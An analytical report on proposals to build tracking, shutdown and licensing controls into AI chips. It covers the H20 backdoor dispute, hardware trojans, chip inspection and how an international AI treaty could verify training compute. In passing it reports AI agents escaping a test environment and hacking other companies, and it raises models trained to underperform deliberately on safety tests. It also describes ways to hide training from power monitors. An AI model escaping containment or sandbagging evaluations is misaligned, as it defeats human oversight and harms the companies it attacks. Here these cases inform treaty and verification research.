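The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein replied more modestly that secure access is plausible enough to justify trying to develop it. Rozenshtein relied partly on a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, though Schneier thinks Rozenshtein misread it. The claim is a reasonable argument for research, but it would not justify a mandate. Schneier wants every access proposal to be fully specified and to pass a basic security analysis before anybody debates it, which seems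 a fair condition for a compulsory chip control too.

Supporters of access can also reply that it should be judged by how much extra harm it causes, not against a standard of perfect security. Every large network has flaws, and Salt Typhoon would have done a lot of damage even if CALEA had never existed. "Keys Under Doormats" argues well that the extra harm could be large, but a general argument can't measure it for a particular design.

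### How far the comparison with chips goes

Complexity and concentrated targets are also problems for chips, but the argument about forward secrecy doesn't apply to the chip proposals, because neither a location check nor a licence needs a key to anyone's messages. Deciding which governments can use the access may be harder for chips than for phones, since a government that can stop a foreign company's computers has more leverage than one that can read a suspect's texts.

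Each kind of control has a different closest precedent:

| Chip control | Closest precedent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The FBI's surveillance records | The locations of many large data centres are already public |
| "Off" command | The satellite modems | Operators could filter out commands, though only if the law let them |
| Expiring licence | Ericsson's expired certificate | Ericsson wanted its equipment to keep running, whereas a licensing office may want a chip to stop |
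| Hidden access in firmware | Juniper and Crypto AG | Nobody is openly proposing this for chips |

People also notice a shutdown sooner than they notice eavesdropping. Eavesdropping can go on for years, as it did at Juniper, because it leaves the victim's machine working. Drivers in Austin and internet customers across Europe knew almost immediately that something was wrong. An attacker with an "off" command could therefore use it only a few times before operators started blocking it, though one use might be enough to achieve the attacker's goal.

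Chip controls might also be easier to guard than wiretaps. Police forces across a country request wiretaps, and every carrier needs staff and equipment to carry them out. A single office with a few dozen vetted employees could run location checks. This advantage is smaller for expiring licences, which would need a much larger and busier system to cover millions of chips.

These cases are a biased sample. An interception system that runs for 30 years without a breach doesn't make the news, and neither does a car lender whose passwords never leak. Telephone companies in many countries have interception systems, so counting only the scandals makes the risk look higher than it is. The count can also make the risk look too low, because competent spies can go undetected. The intruders in Athens might have stayed hidden for years if their own update hadn't broken the text messages.

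These cases are good evidence for Nvidia's claim that access built for one party attracts others, especially where the operators neglected basic security. They do not adequately support the stronger claim that every such system is eventually compromised. They also do not provide a yearly failure rate, because nobody knows how many comparable systems exist or how many intrusions remain undiscovered.

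## Whether buyers and rival states can trust the hardware

The Athens wiretaps and the rigging of Crypto AG's machines stayed secret for so long because the equipment kept working normally. An AI chip with a backdoor could also work normally. Nvidia says its chips contain no backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise, but a customer in Shanghai or Paris cannot confirm this by examining a chip.

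### Why absence is hard to prove

Proving that a chip has no hidden access is harder than proving that it has some, because it requires accounting for everything the chip can do instead of finding one example. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a licence-checking block in Petrie's off-switch design needs fewer than 40,000. A hidden circuit of that size would use less than one in two million of the chip's transistors.

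Testing the chip in use does not help much, because a hidden function can stay inactive until it is triggered. If the trigger were one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Most of the firmware is closed, and even a complete check of it would be out of date after the next update. The server around the chip also contains parts from many other suppliers, and several of those parts run their own firmware.

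Chips also have undocumented functions for innocent reasons, and from the outside these can look the same as deliberate backdoors. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky found that spies had broken into its employees' iPhones partly by using hardware registers that Apple had not documented and its firmware did not use. Kaspersky guessed that the registers were there for debugging or by mistake. Russia's security service accused Apple of helping American intelligence, and Apple denied it.

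Even a weak accusation can be expensive for a hardware maker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips into Super Micro's server boards, and the company's shares fell about 40 percent that day. Apple and Amazon denied finding any such chips, and outside investigators hired by Super Micro found none. Bloomberg stood by its story.

### What inspection can find

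A buyer with enough influence could ask to review the chip's design files, although Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to keep them private. Reviewers might find a suspicious circuit, but the files for a modern chip are enormous, and a review would not show what the foundry made. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with an extra component about the size of a single logic gate. The component stored a little charge each time a chosen wire switched, and a program that switched the wire often enough could take control of the processor. An attacker at the foundry could add such a component without changing the design files, so even a perfect review would miss it.

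Photographing the finished silicon can catch changes of this kind. In a 2023 study, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared electron-microscope images of four chips with design files they had deliberately altered. They found 37 of the 40 differences. All three misses were on the most modern of the four, a 28-nanometre chip, and the features on an H100 are much smaller.

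Photographing every layer destroys the chip, so the result directly covers only that sample. If somebody had altered one chip in a hundred, a buyer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. An attacker who altered only the chips going to a single ministry would be even harder to catch. The buyer also needs a trustworthy design file to compare the photographs with. If the designer added the access, it would be in both the file and the chip, so the comparison would not reveal it.

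If Nvidia published all its firmware source code, outsiders could search it for hidden commands, then compile it and check that the result matches the file the chip runs. Nvidia published the source of part of its driver in 2022 but kept the firmware on the chip closed. Even fully open firmware would not reveal a circuit that the firmware never uses, such as the registers in the iPhone.

From 2010, the Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment and source code under the supervision of British officials. In 2019, after nearly ten years of this access, the centre's oversight board said it could offer only limited assurance about the equipment's security. Huawei built its software so inconsistently that the centre could not confirm that the code it had studied was the code running in British networks. The inspections showed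 that Huawei's engineering was poor and found serious flaws, which officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused, but they did not establish whether the equipment was safe.

Network monitoring is probably the best value for most buyers. The operator records all network traffic into and out of the data centre and blocks connections it does not recognise. This would catch a chip that regularly contacted an unfamiliar server, but not one that stayed silent until it received a trigger hidden in ordinary data. It also would not stop a timer built into the chip.

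Cutting the machines off from the internet is more effective, because a spy would have trouble sending commands or getting data out. A cloud company can't do this, since its customers have to reach the chips, but it can still delay updates and use some machines from another maker. These measures limit the damage if a chip is compromised, but they do not prove that it isn't.

### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its performance within the US export limits of the time. The US government blocked the chip in April 2025, then agreed in mid-July to let sales resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports the regulator's claim that tracking and remote-shutdown technologies built into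 the H20 made it vulnerable.

The regulator offered little public evidence. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies as already mature. The statement described no test, circuit or piece of code. Chinese experts who supported the summons also spoke conditionally, saying that such risks would badly hurt Nvidia "if validated", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

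The concern about tracking had some basis. A week earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had told officials to explore "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips, so Chinese readers could reasonably ask which features already existed. The plan was probably referring to attestation, which lets a chip sign a reply that a server can time to estimate the chip's distance. This is far from a hidden tracker because it works only if the owner lets the chip reply. There was no comparable evidence for the claim about remote shutdown, although Nvidia could presumably write firmware that stopped the chip.

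Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. It then published the "No Backdoors" post in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post had to persuade Beijing that Nvidia's chips contained no such controls, and also persuade Congress that they should never be added.

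The summons carried little legal risk. Geopolitechs explains that it was not a penalty, and that fines for the violations in question would be at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater risk was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

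No formal review of Nvidia seems to have followed, and the regulator has apparently never published a technical finding. Chinese officials used less formal pressure. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips.

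Chinese companies still wanted better Nvidia chips. After President Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and the companies sent back edits, according to a congressional summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The Commerce Department may or may not have adopted the edits, but the companies' effort suggests they did not consider the chips unusable.

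Chinese state media were less enthusiastic. When Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March 2026, Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) and its related coverage carried a headline quoting an analyst who said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

Chinese public bodies still seem to have sought restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents. The review found about $3.2 billion in projects and equipment deals involving the chips. That total includes plans as well as completed installations, so it overstates what the buyers had received. The projects involved universities, state-owned engineering groups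 and ventures with local government backing.

Any fear of a backdoor did not stop two organisations from acquiring Nvidia chips. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, according to Reuters. A company in Shanghai disclosed that it had a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* reports that a Shanghai government agency wholly owns the leasing firm.

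### Beijing's silence on the tracking requirement

By 5 December 2026 the Chinese government had apparently made no public comment on Nvidia's new tracking requirement for overseas neoclouds, though it had opportunities to do so. On 3 December the foreign ministry responded to Jensen Huang's admission about smuggling by saying it did not know the details and that its position had not changed, according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’*. ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026) reports that the next day a spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the hearing by objecting to politicising technology and exaggerating security concerns. His quoted remarks do not mention location software.

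Beijing reacted much more strongly to the US rule of 16 November, which restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Guo calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

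One reason for the difference may be that the tracking requirement applies to cloud companies outside China. The November rule also threatens something China needs more. Still, Beijing issued a summons in 2025 over a mere proposal to track chips but made no comparable protest over an actual requirement in 2026, so it is less likely that tracking itself was its main complaint.

### Security, bargaining and domestic chips

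China has a genuine security concern. American intelligence sold compromised encryption machines through Crypto AG, and US authorities have hidden trackers in server shipments. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested using domestic ones for highly sensitive posts. That is sensible advice even if a backdoor is unlikely. Huang made a similar point to the Senate, saying the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on US technology.

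Given its timing, the summons looks more like bargaining. It came during trade talks, soon after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly described the H20 as an outdated chip whose sale would hold back Huawei. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the two countries had a tacit deal by late 2026 that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. In such a relationship, a complaint about American chips is useful to China in bargaining even if nobody expects to find anything wrong with them.

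Support for domestic chips explains why the pressure continued after Washington offered better products. Doubts about the reliability of foreign chips help Chinese chipmakers but hurt Chinese AI developers. The day after the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent.

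Outsiders cannot measure how much each motive contributed, but a government mainly worried about spying would probably have published technical evidence, or at least kept the chips away from a university with military ties. The security concern is a good explanation for the rules on sensitive sites but a poor one for the whole campaign.

### Western suspicion of Chinese equipment

American and European officials have made almost exactly the same accusation against Chinese manufacturers that China made against Nvidia. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters connect solar panels to the electricity grid, so someone who could switch off many inverters at once might cause blackouts. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not name the manufacturers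 or say how many devices they had examined.

The same report described a real shutdown in November 2024, when somebody in China disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not determine how many inverters stopped. The incident seems to have been commercial rather than military, but it is better evidence of remote shutdown than anything China has published about the H20.

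In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older Dutch bus inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network for diagnostics and software updates, and this access included the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the company could in theory use this access to stop the bus. The Dutch bus did not allow over-the-air updates. Yutong said it followed the law wherever its vehicles operated.

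Ruter found an ordinary maintenance channel in the Yutong bus and no evidence that anyone had misused it. It also found that removing the bus's SIM card would cut the connection. The channel gives Yutong the same power that Nvidia holds through its firmware-signing key, except that an Nvidia customer can decline an update. A Western government that considers the Yutong channel unacceptable cannot easily tell China not to worry about Nvidia's firmware.

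### European dependence on American technology

European governments have started to ask the same questions about their ally, the United States. In March 2025 politicians in several countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. The American office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch. This was only partly reassuring, because the aircraft need American software updates and spare parts. If a country lost access to these, its fleet would decline over months rather than stop working immediately.

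The International Criminal Court in The Hague gave Europeans a more concrete example. The United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and that May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

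No European company sells a serious rival to Nvidia's chips for training large models. In 2025 even Mistral, the French developer that many Europeans see as their best hope of independence, announced a computing centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The United States can already refuse to sell Europe the next generation, but chips already delivered would keep working. If chips needed a licence that expired, the United States could also stop chips Europeans had bought by refusing to renew it. A read-only location check would not give it that power, so European governments have much more reason to resist expiring licences than location checks.

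### Two predictions about sales

NVIDIA predicts that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and others add that buyers would switch to other suppliers. By contrast, companies that sell tracking technology argued in a June 2026 letter that Washington could safely approve more exports if it could verify where chips were.

Past scandals give the first prediction some support. Micron lost business in China after its failed review. In late 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence exploited network equipment, Cisco reported that its orders from China had fallen by 18 percent. Its orders fell in several other emerging markets too, so weak economies may have contributed. However, these customers were reacting to hidden access or a government order, not to a published location check.

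The newer evidence mostly concerns export limits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* warns that the November rule could strengthen Huawei. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets 24 percent of its AI computing power from rented chips abroad and 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips. If enforcement cut off these sources, Chinese developers would have to buy more domestic chips whether or not they trusted Nvidia.

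Judging by the first few weeks, Chinese AI companies could not switch quickly to domestic chips. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, might have to delay its next model until 2027, and The Information reported that Moonshot AI had abandoned a $150 million data-centre deal in Indonesia. Both companies would have had less trouble with an equally good domestic alternative.

Cloud companies elsewhere have complained too. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told customers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". The harm would come from losing Chinese customers, and location software would not by itself cause a Malaysian company to lose any.

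Even less evidence supports the prediction that verification will increase exports. So far, politics has affected approvals far more than tracking has. The US government had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, long before Nvidia required anyone to use its tracking software. The November rule then tightened access, and National Law Review describes no easier route in it for chips with a verified location.

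Verification might still matter in South-East Asia. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). Honest data centre operators there have a lot to gain from any system that lets deliveries resume. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its chips, so the Malaysian government does not seem hostile to scrutiny.

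Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to avoid a costly legal duty and to sell in China. Huang argues that a total ban would speed up the development of Chinese processors, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The tracking firms would gain customers from a mandate. Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence than either side's arguments. It warned that controls would destroy trust, but it now imposes location software on some of its customers, so it presumably does not expect many of them to leave over it.

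Three sets of figures would help to decide the matter:

- Nvidia's sales to neoclouds outside the United States, which must use the software, compared with its sales to similar customers that don't have to. A gap that opened after November 2026 would support Nvidia's original warning, though the new export rule started in the same month and its effect would have to be separated out.
- The Commerce Department's approval rates and waiting times for buyers with and without location checks. If verified buyers did no better, the tracking firms would be wrong.
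- Tenders outside China that exclude chips with compulsory tracking. These would show mistrust more directly than sales figures, which also depend on price and supply.

None of these figures will be a good test of Nvidia's warning while its chips are scarce. A customer who has waited months for delivery will accept terms that it might refuse if AMD or Huawei could deliver a comparable chip next week.

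### Whether disclosure restores trust

Nvidia has responded to worries about its tracking software by making the code of the data-collecting program public, so customers can check what data leaves their buildings. This is better than a tracker hidden in a shipping box, because customers can decide in advance which machines to expose to tracking and can notice if the software's behaviour changes.

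But the published code covers only that program and cannot show that the firmware beneath it is clean. Buyers who know that US government investigators have hidden tracking devices in server shipments also have less reason to believe a promise that the published software is the only tracking in use.

Publicity can cause suspicion. The Chinese regulator built its case against the H20 from a public debate in Washington, and would have had much less to cite if Congress had never discussed location checks. Secrecy would still have been worse for the United States, because the discovery of a hidden control would have proved China right.

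Whether buyers can refuse location software matters at least as much as whether they understand its code. A Malaysian cloud company that installs the software to win a licence can judge whether the trade is worth it. If the company must install it to get any chips at all, it may understand the code perfectly and still resent the requirement, mostly because it expects further demands. Washington could reduce that fear by setting legal limits, such as a ban on using location data for anything except export enforcement, and by letting independent auditors check that officials comply.

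Such promises would probably satisfy many buyers in allied countries, which can complain through courts and diplomats. They would do little to reassure China. Even if the Chinese government read every line of the code and agreed that it only reports a location, it would still object that the reports go to an American company working with an American enforcement agency.

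## What a treaty on AI would need to verify

Supporters of built-in chip controls often argue that rival governments would need them to check on each other if they agreed to limit AI. Governments may want to limit how fast AI advances or how large a model anyone may train, but none would keep to such a limit if it had only its rivals' promises to rely on. They would need ways to measure the computing used for training, which outsiders can detect and measure because training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity. Many proposals add that some of this measurement has to happen inside the chip, which is the weakest step in the argument.

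### Who has asked for the ability to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The signers ask the US government to work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

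Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes an open letter whose signers want the option of slowing down, not an immediate slowdown. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a set capability level, in one country or worldwide.

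The signers are employees, and their employers have not all made the same request. But a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

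There is less evidence that governments want this. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which suggests that this work is not well advanced.

Some critics of the letter say cooperation is impossible because of China. O'Callahan (2026) replies that keeping AI under control is obviously in the Chinese Communist Party's interest too. That is plausible, but a government can want everyone to slow down and still be tempted to cheat.

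### Why both sides have to trust the device

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why promises would not be enough. A state that held back alone could fall behind its rivals without becoming much safer. If it secured its own models against terrorists, for example, they might use another country's. States can also break their promises. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

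Export enforcers don't need chip owners to trust the device, but under a treaty governments would inspect each other. Each government would have to believe the device's reports about its rival's data centres, and also let the same device near its own most valuable AI models without fear of theft or sabotage.

If one state controls a verification device, the other state cannot trust the device's reports or be sure that it is safe to install. Suppose the checks relied on firmware that only Nvidia could sign. The US government could order Nvidia to make American chips falsely report that they were obeying the treaty, and China would have no way to tell. China would also have to worry that an update might copy its models or stop its chips. The United States would have the same worries about a device that Huawei controlled. The treaty would fail even if the controlling state were honest, because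 its rival could not confirm that it was.

In other ways, a treaty is easier to check than an export rule. The host government has agreed to the checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. They also limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for months. A few dozen missing chips would matter little on that scale, but under an export rule each one might be a separate crime.

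The harder task for a treaty is to establish what the chips are doing. A location check can't do that, and an inspector who read the chips' memory would see secrets that no company or government would agree to reveal.

### How much computing a state could hide

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear materials. International nuclear export rules cover goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. Belfield accepts that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

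Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, test how well outsiders could find chips that a state did not declare. Using data from Epoch AI, they report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think most of the rest can probably be traced too. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, which is roughly the most chips a secret cluster could contain.

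Satellites can find large sites fairly well. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its small size. One automated test on satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

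Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a maximum number of operations for training a model. The maximum is 10<sup>24</sup> in one proposal, 10<sup>25</sup> in another and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, a reasonable rate for training, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would exceed the lowest limit in three days and the middle one in a month, but would need about eight years to exceed the highest. The container with 100 H100s could exceed the lowest limit in ten months.

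Satellites could thus help verify compliance with a high limit but not a low one, and the limit would have to fall over time as better algorithms reduced the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. Training a model over the internet also makes the work easier to hide. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. In one project, the machines had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes.

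### What inspectors would check

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, each state would declare its large clusters and confidentially report how it used them. Inspectors would then look for four kinds of violation:

- a false description of a declared job;
- an accurate description of a job that breaks the rules, in the hope that nobody notices;
- an undeclared job in a known data centre;
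- an undeclared data centre.

A careful cheat would choose whichever of these was hardest to catch, so improving the other checks would add little.

| Question | Evidence from the chip | Evidence from outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and where? | Signed identities and timed replies | Declarations, factory records, inspections, satellite and heat images, electricity records |
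| How large was a training run? | A secure count of operations, saved copies of the model | Chip-hours, power meters, repeating parts of the training |
| What kind of work are the chips doing? | Attestation, activity logs | Changes in power use, devices on the network cables, records of data-centre traffic |

Counting chip-hours is the simplest way to limit the size of a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a data centre that records its chips' work, lets inspectors confirm most of it, and then shows that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 90 percent, the remaining 720,000 would be enough for about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That would satisfy a treaty limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at least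 for that month, but not a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would choose one copy, redo the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next copy. They could do this on a small cluster that both sides had secured, so that neither could steal the model. Ansari notes that current versions of this method are not provably secure and that no version yet works at the scale of a leading model.

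### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal for hardware to verify a treaty is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) designed it for ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, and describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The major powers could use the device to verify compliance without needing an inspector they all trusted.

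Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. To check the size of a training run, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it can see the data and instructions going in and out.
2. It counts the chip's operations and signs the result.
3. Guarantee processors throughout the data centre exchange these signed counts and add them up, without counting anything twice.
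4. The inspectors receive one statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train". They do not learn the exact number or anything about the model's design.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip. This system would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

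The parties would choose the rules. In the mildest version, the chip's owner decides what to prove, and the device restricts nothing. In the strictest, a group of states sets limits that the device enforces, and the device accepts new rules only if enough of those states approve. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received an update about every three months. That would amount to an expiring licence, with the dangers described earlier. If the parties could not agree on an update, every chip might stop working.

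The design would be public, so that American and Chinese engineers could both look for backdoors. Inspectors would still have to scan samples of finished chips and compare them with the design, a step Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. The comparison should be easier for a small, separate processor than for an H100, especially if the parties chose an older manufacturing process with larger features.

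No complete FlexHEG exists. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne aimed to have the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but a year later Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. Engineers still have to develop an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a government laboratory, and measure how much the AI chip slows down when all its data passes through another processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is possible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

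Rules about what a model can do would also be hard to verify with a FlexHEG. It could prove that a model had passed a safety test, but it couldn't easily prove that the developer hadn't trained the model to perform badly on it on purpose.

### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 review is a useful check on proposals like this one. It covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. It rates each mechanism on a four-point scale, and some ratings vary by version.

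| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Inspections, rough estimates of computing from electricity use |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks through software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Secure counting of operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEGs, off-switches |
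| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Features built into the chip would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. The review estimates that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose such features, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one, so even a project started now might finish too late.

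The finding is right about hardware but less discouraging for treaties as a whole. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of a treaty, and two, inspections and controls on the chipmaking supply chain, already largely exist. Ansari also rates chip registries and power monitoring highly for treaties, and neither requires a new chip. These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss secret progress by chipmakers or intelligence agencies.

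### Seals and nuclear inspections

Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, so a demand for tamper-proof chips might never be met. But doing the same to thousands of chips, one at a time, would be impractical. If each attack left a mark, inspectors would only have to find one marked chip. A large violation would need thousands of altered chips, so even a small random sample would probably include one.

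Ansari considers sabotage in the supply chain a more serious threat. An attacker who altered the design or manufacturing could put the same backdoor in every chip without breaking any seals. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the factories as well as the data centres.

The model for verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, visit sites, install cameras and seals, and take environmental samples. A seal can't stop a government from removing uranium, but it makes secret removal difficult. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper-evident enclosures would be enough for verification. They would require stronger, chip-disabling enclosures only if a state had to guarantee how it would use its chips in future.

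AI chips are harder to police than uranium in some ways. They give off no radiation that border detectors could pick up. A state that had secretly trained a model could also copy it to another country in hours, and dismantling the data centre afterwards would not undo the violation. The nuclear system took decades to build, and Belfield expects that similar institutions for AI could take years or decades.

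Belfield suggests giving states a reason to join. An International AI Agency would inspect data centres, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. That might persuade countries that depend on imports, but it would have less effect on China as its own chips improved.

### Checking from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues provide the best evidence that verification does not need access inside the chip. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely separate ways to verify an AI agreement. Only the first uses security features built into the chip. The second and third use devices outside the chip, which either copy the data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

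The line between devices inside and outside the chip is blurry. Baker and colleagues count FlexHEGs as outside devices because the guarantee processor can monitor a chip's traffic without being part of the chip. The most important question for a treaty is whether the inspector has to rely on the chip's own reports about itself. Outside devices largely remove that need, and some could be fitted to chips already in use.

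Power monitoring has advanced most in the past year. Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often it raised false alarms. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave some figures. Its method needs only a building-level power meter that takes at least two readings a second.

The meter checks for a regular rhythm in power use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate for a moment and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each cycle. A data centre answering users' questions has no such rhythm. The rhythm of real training drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

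In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, varying the work this way also meant that the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

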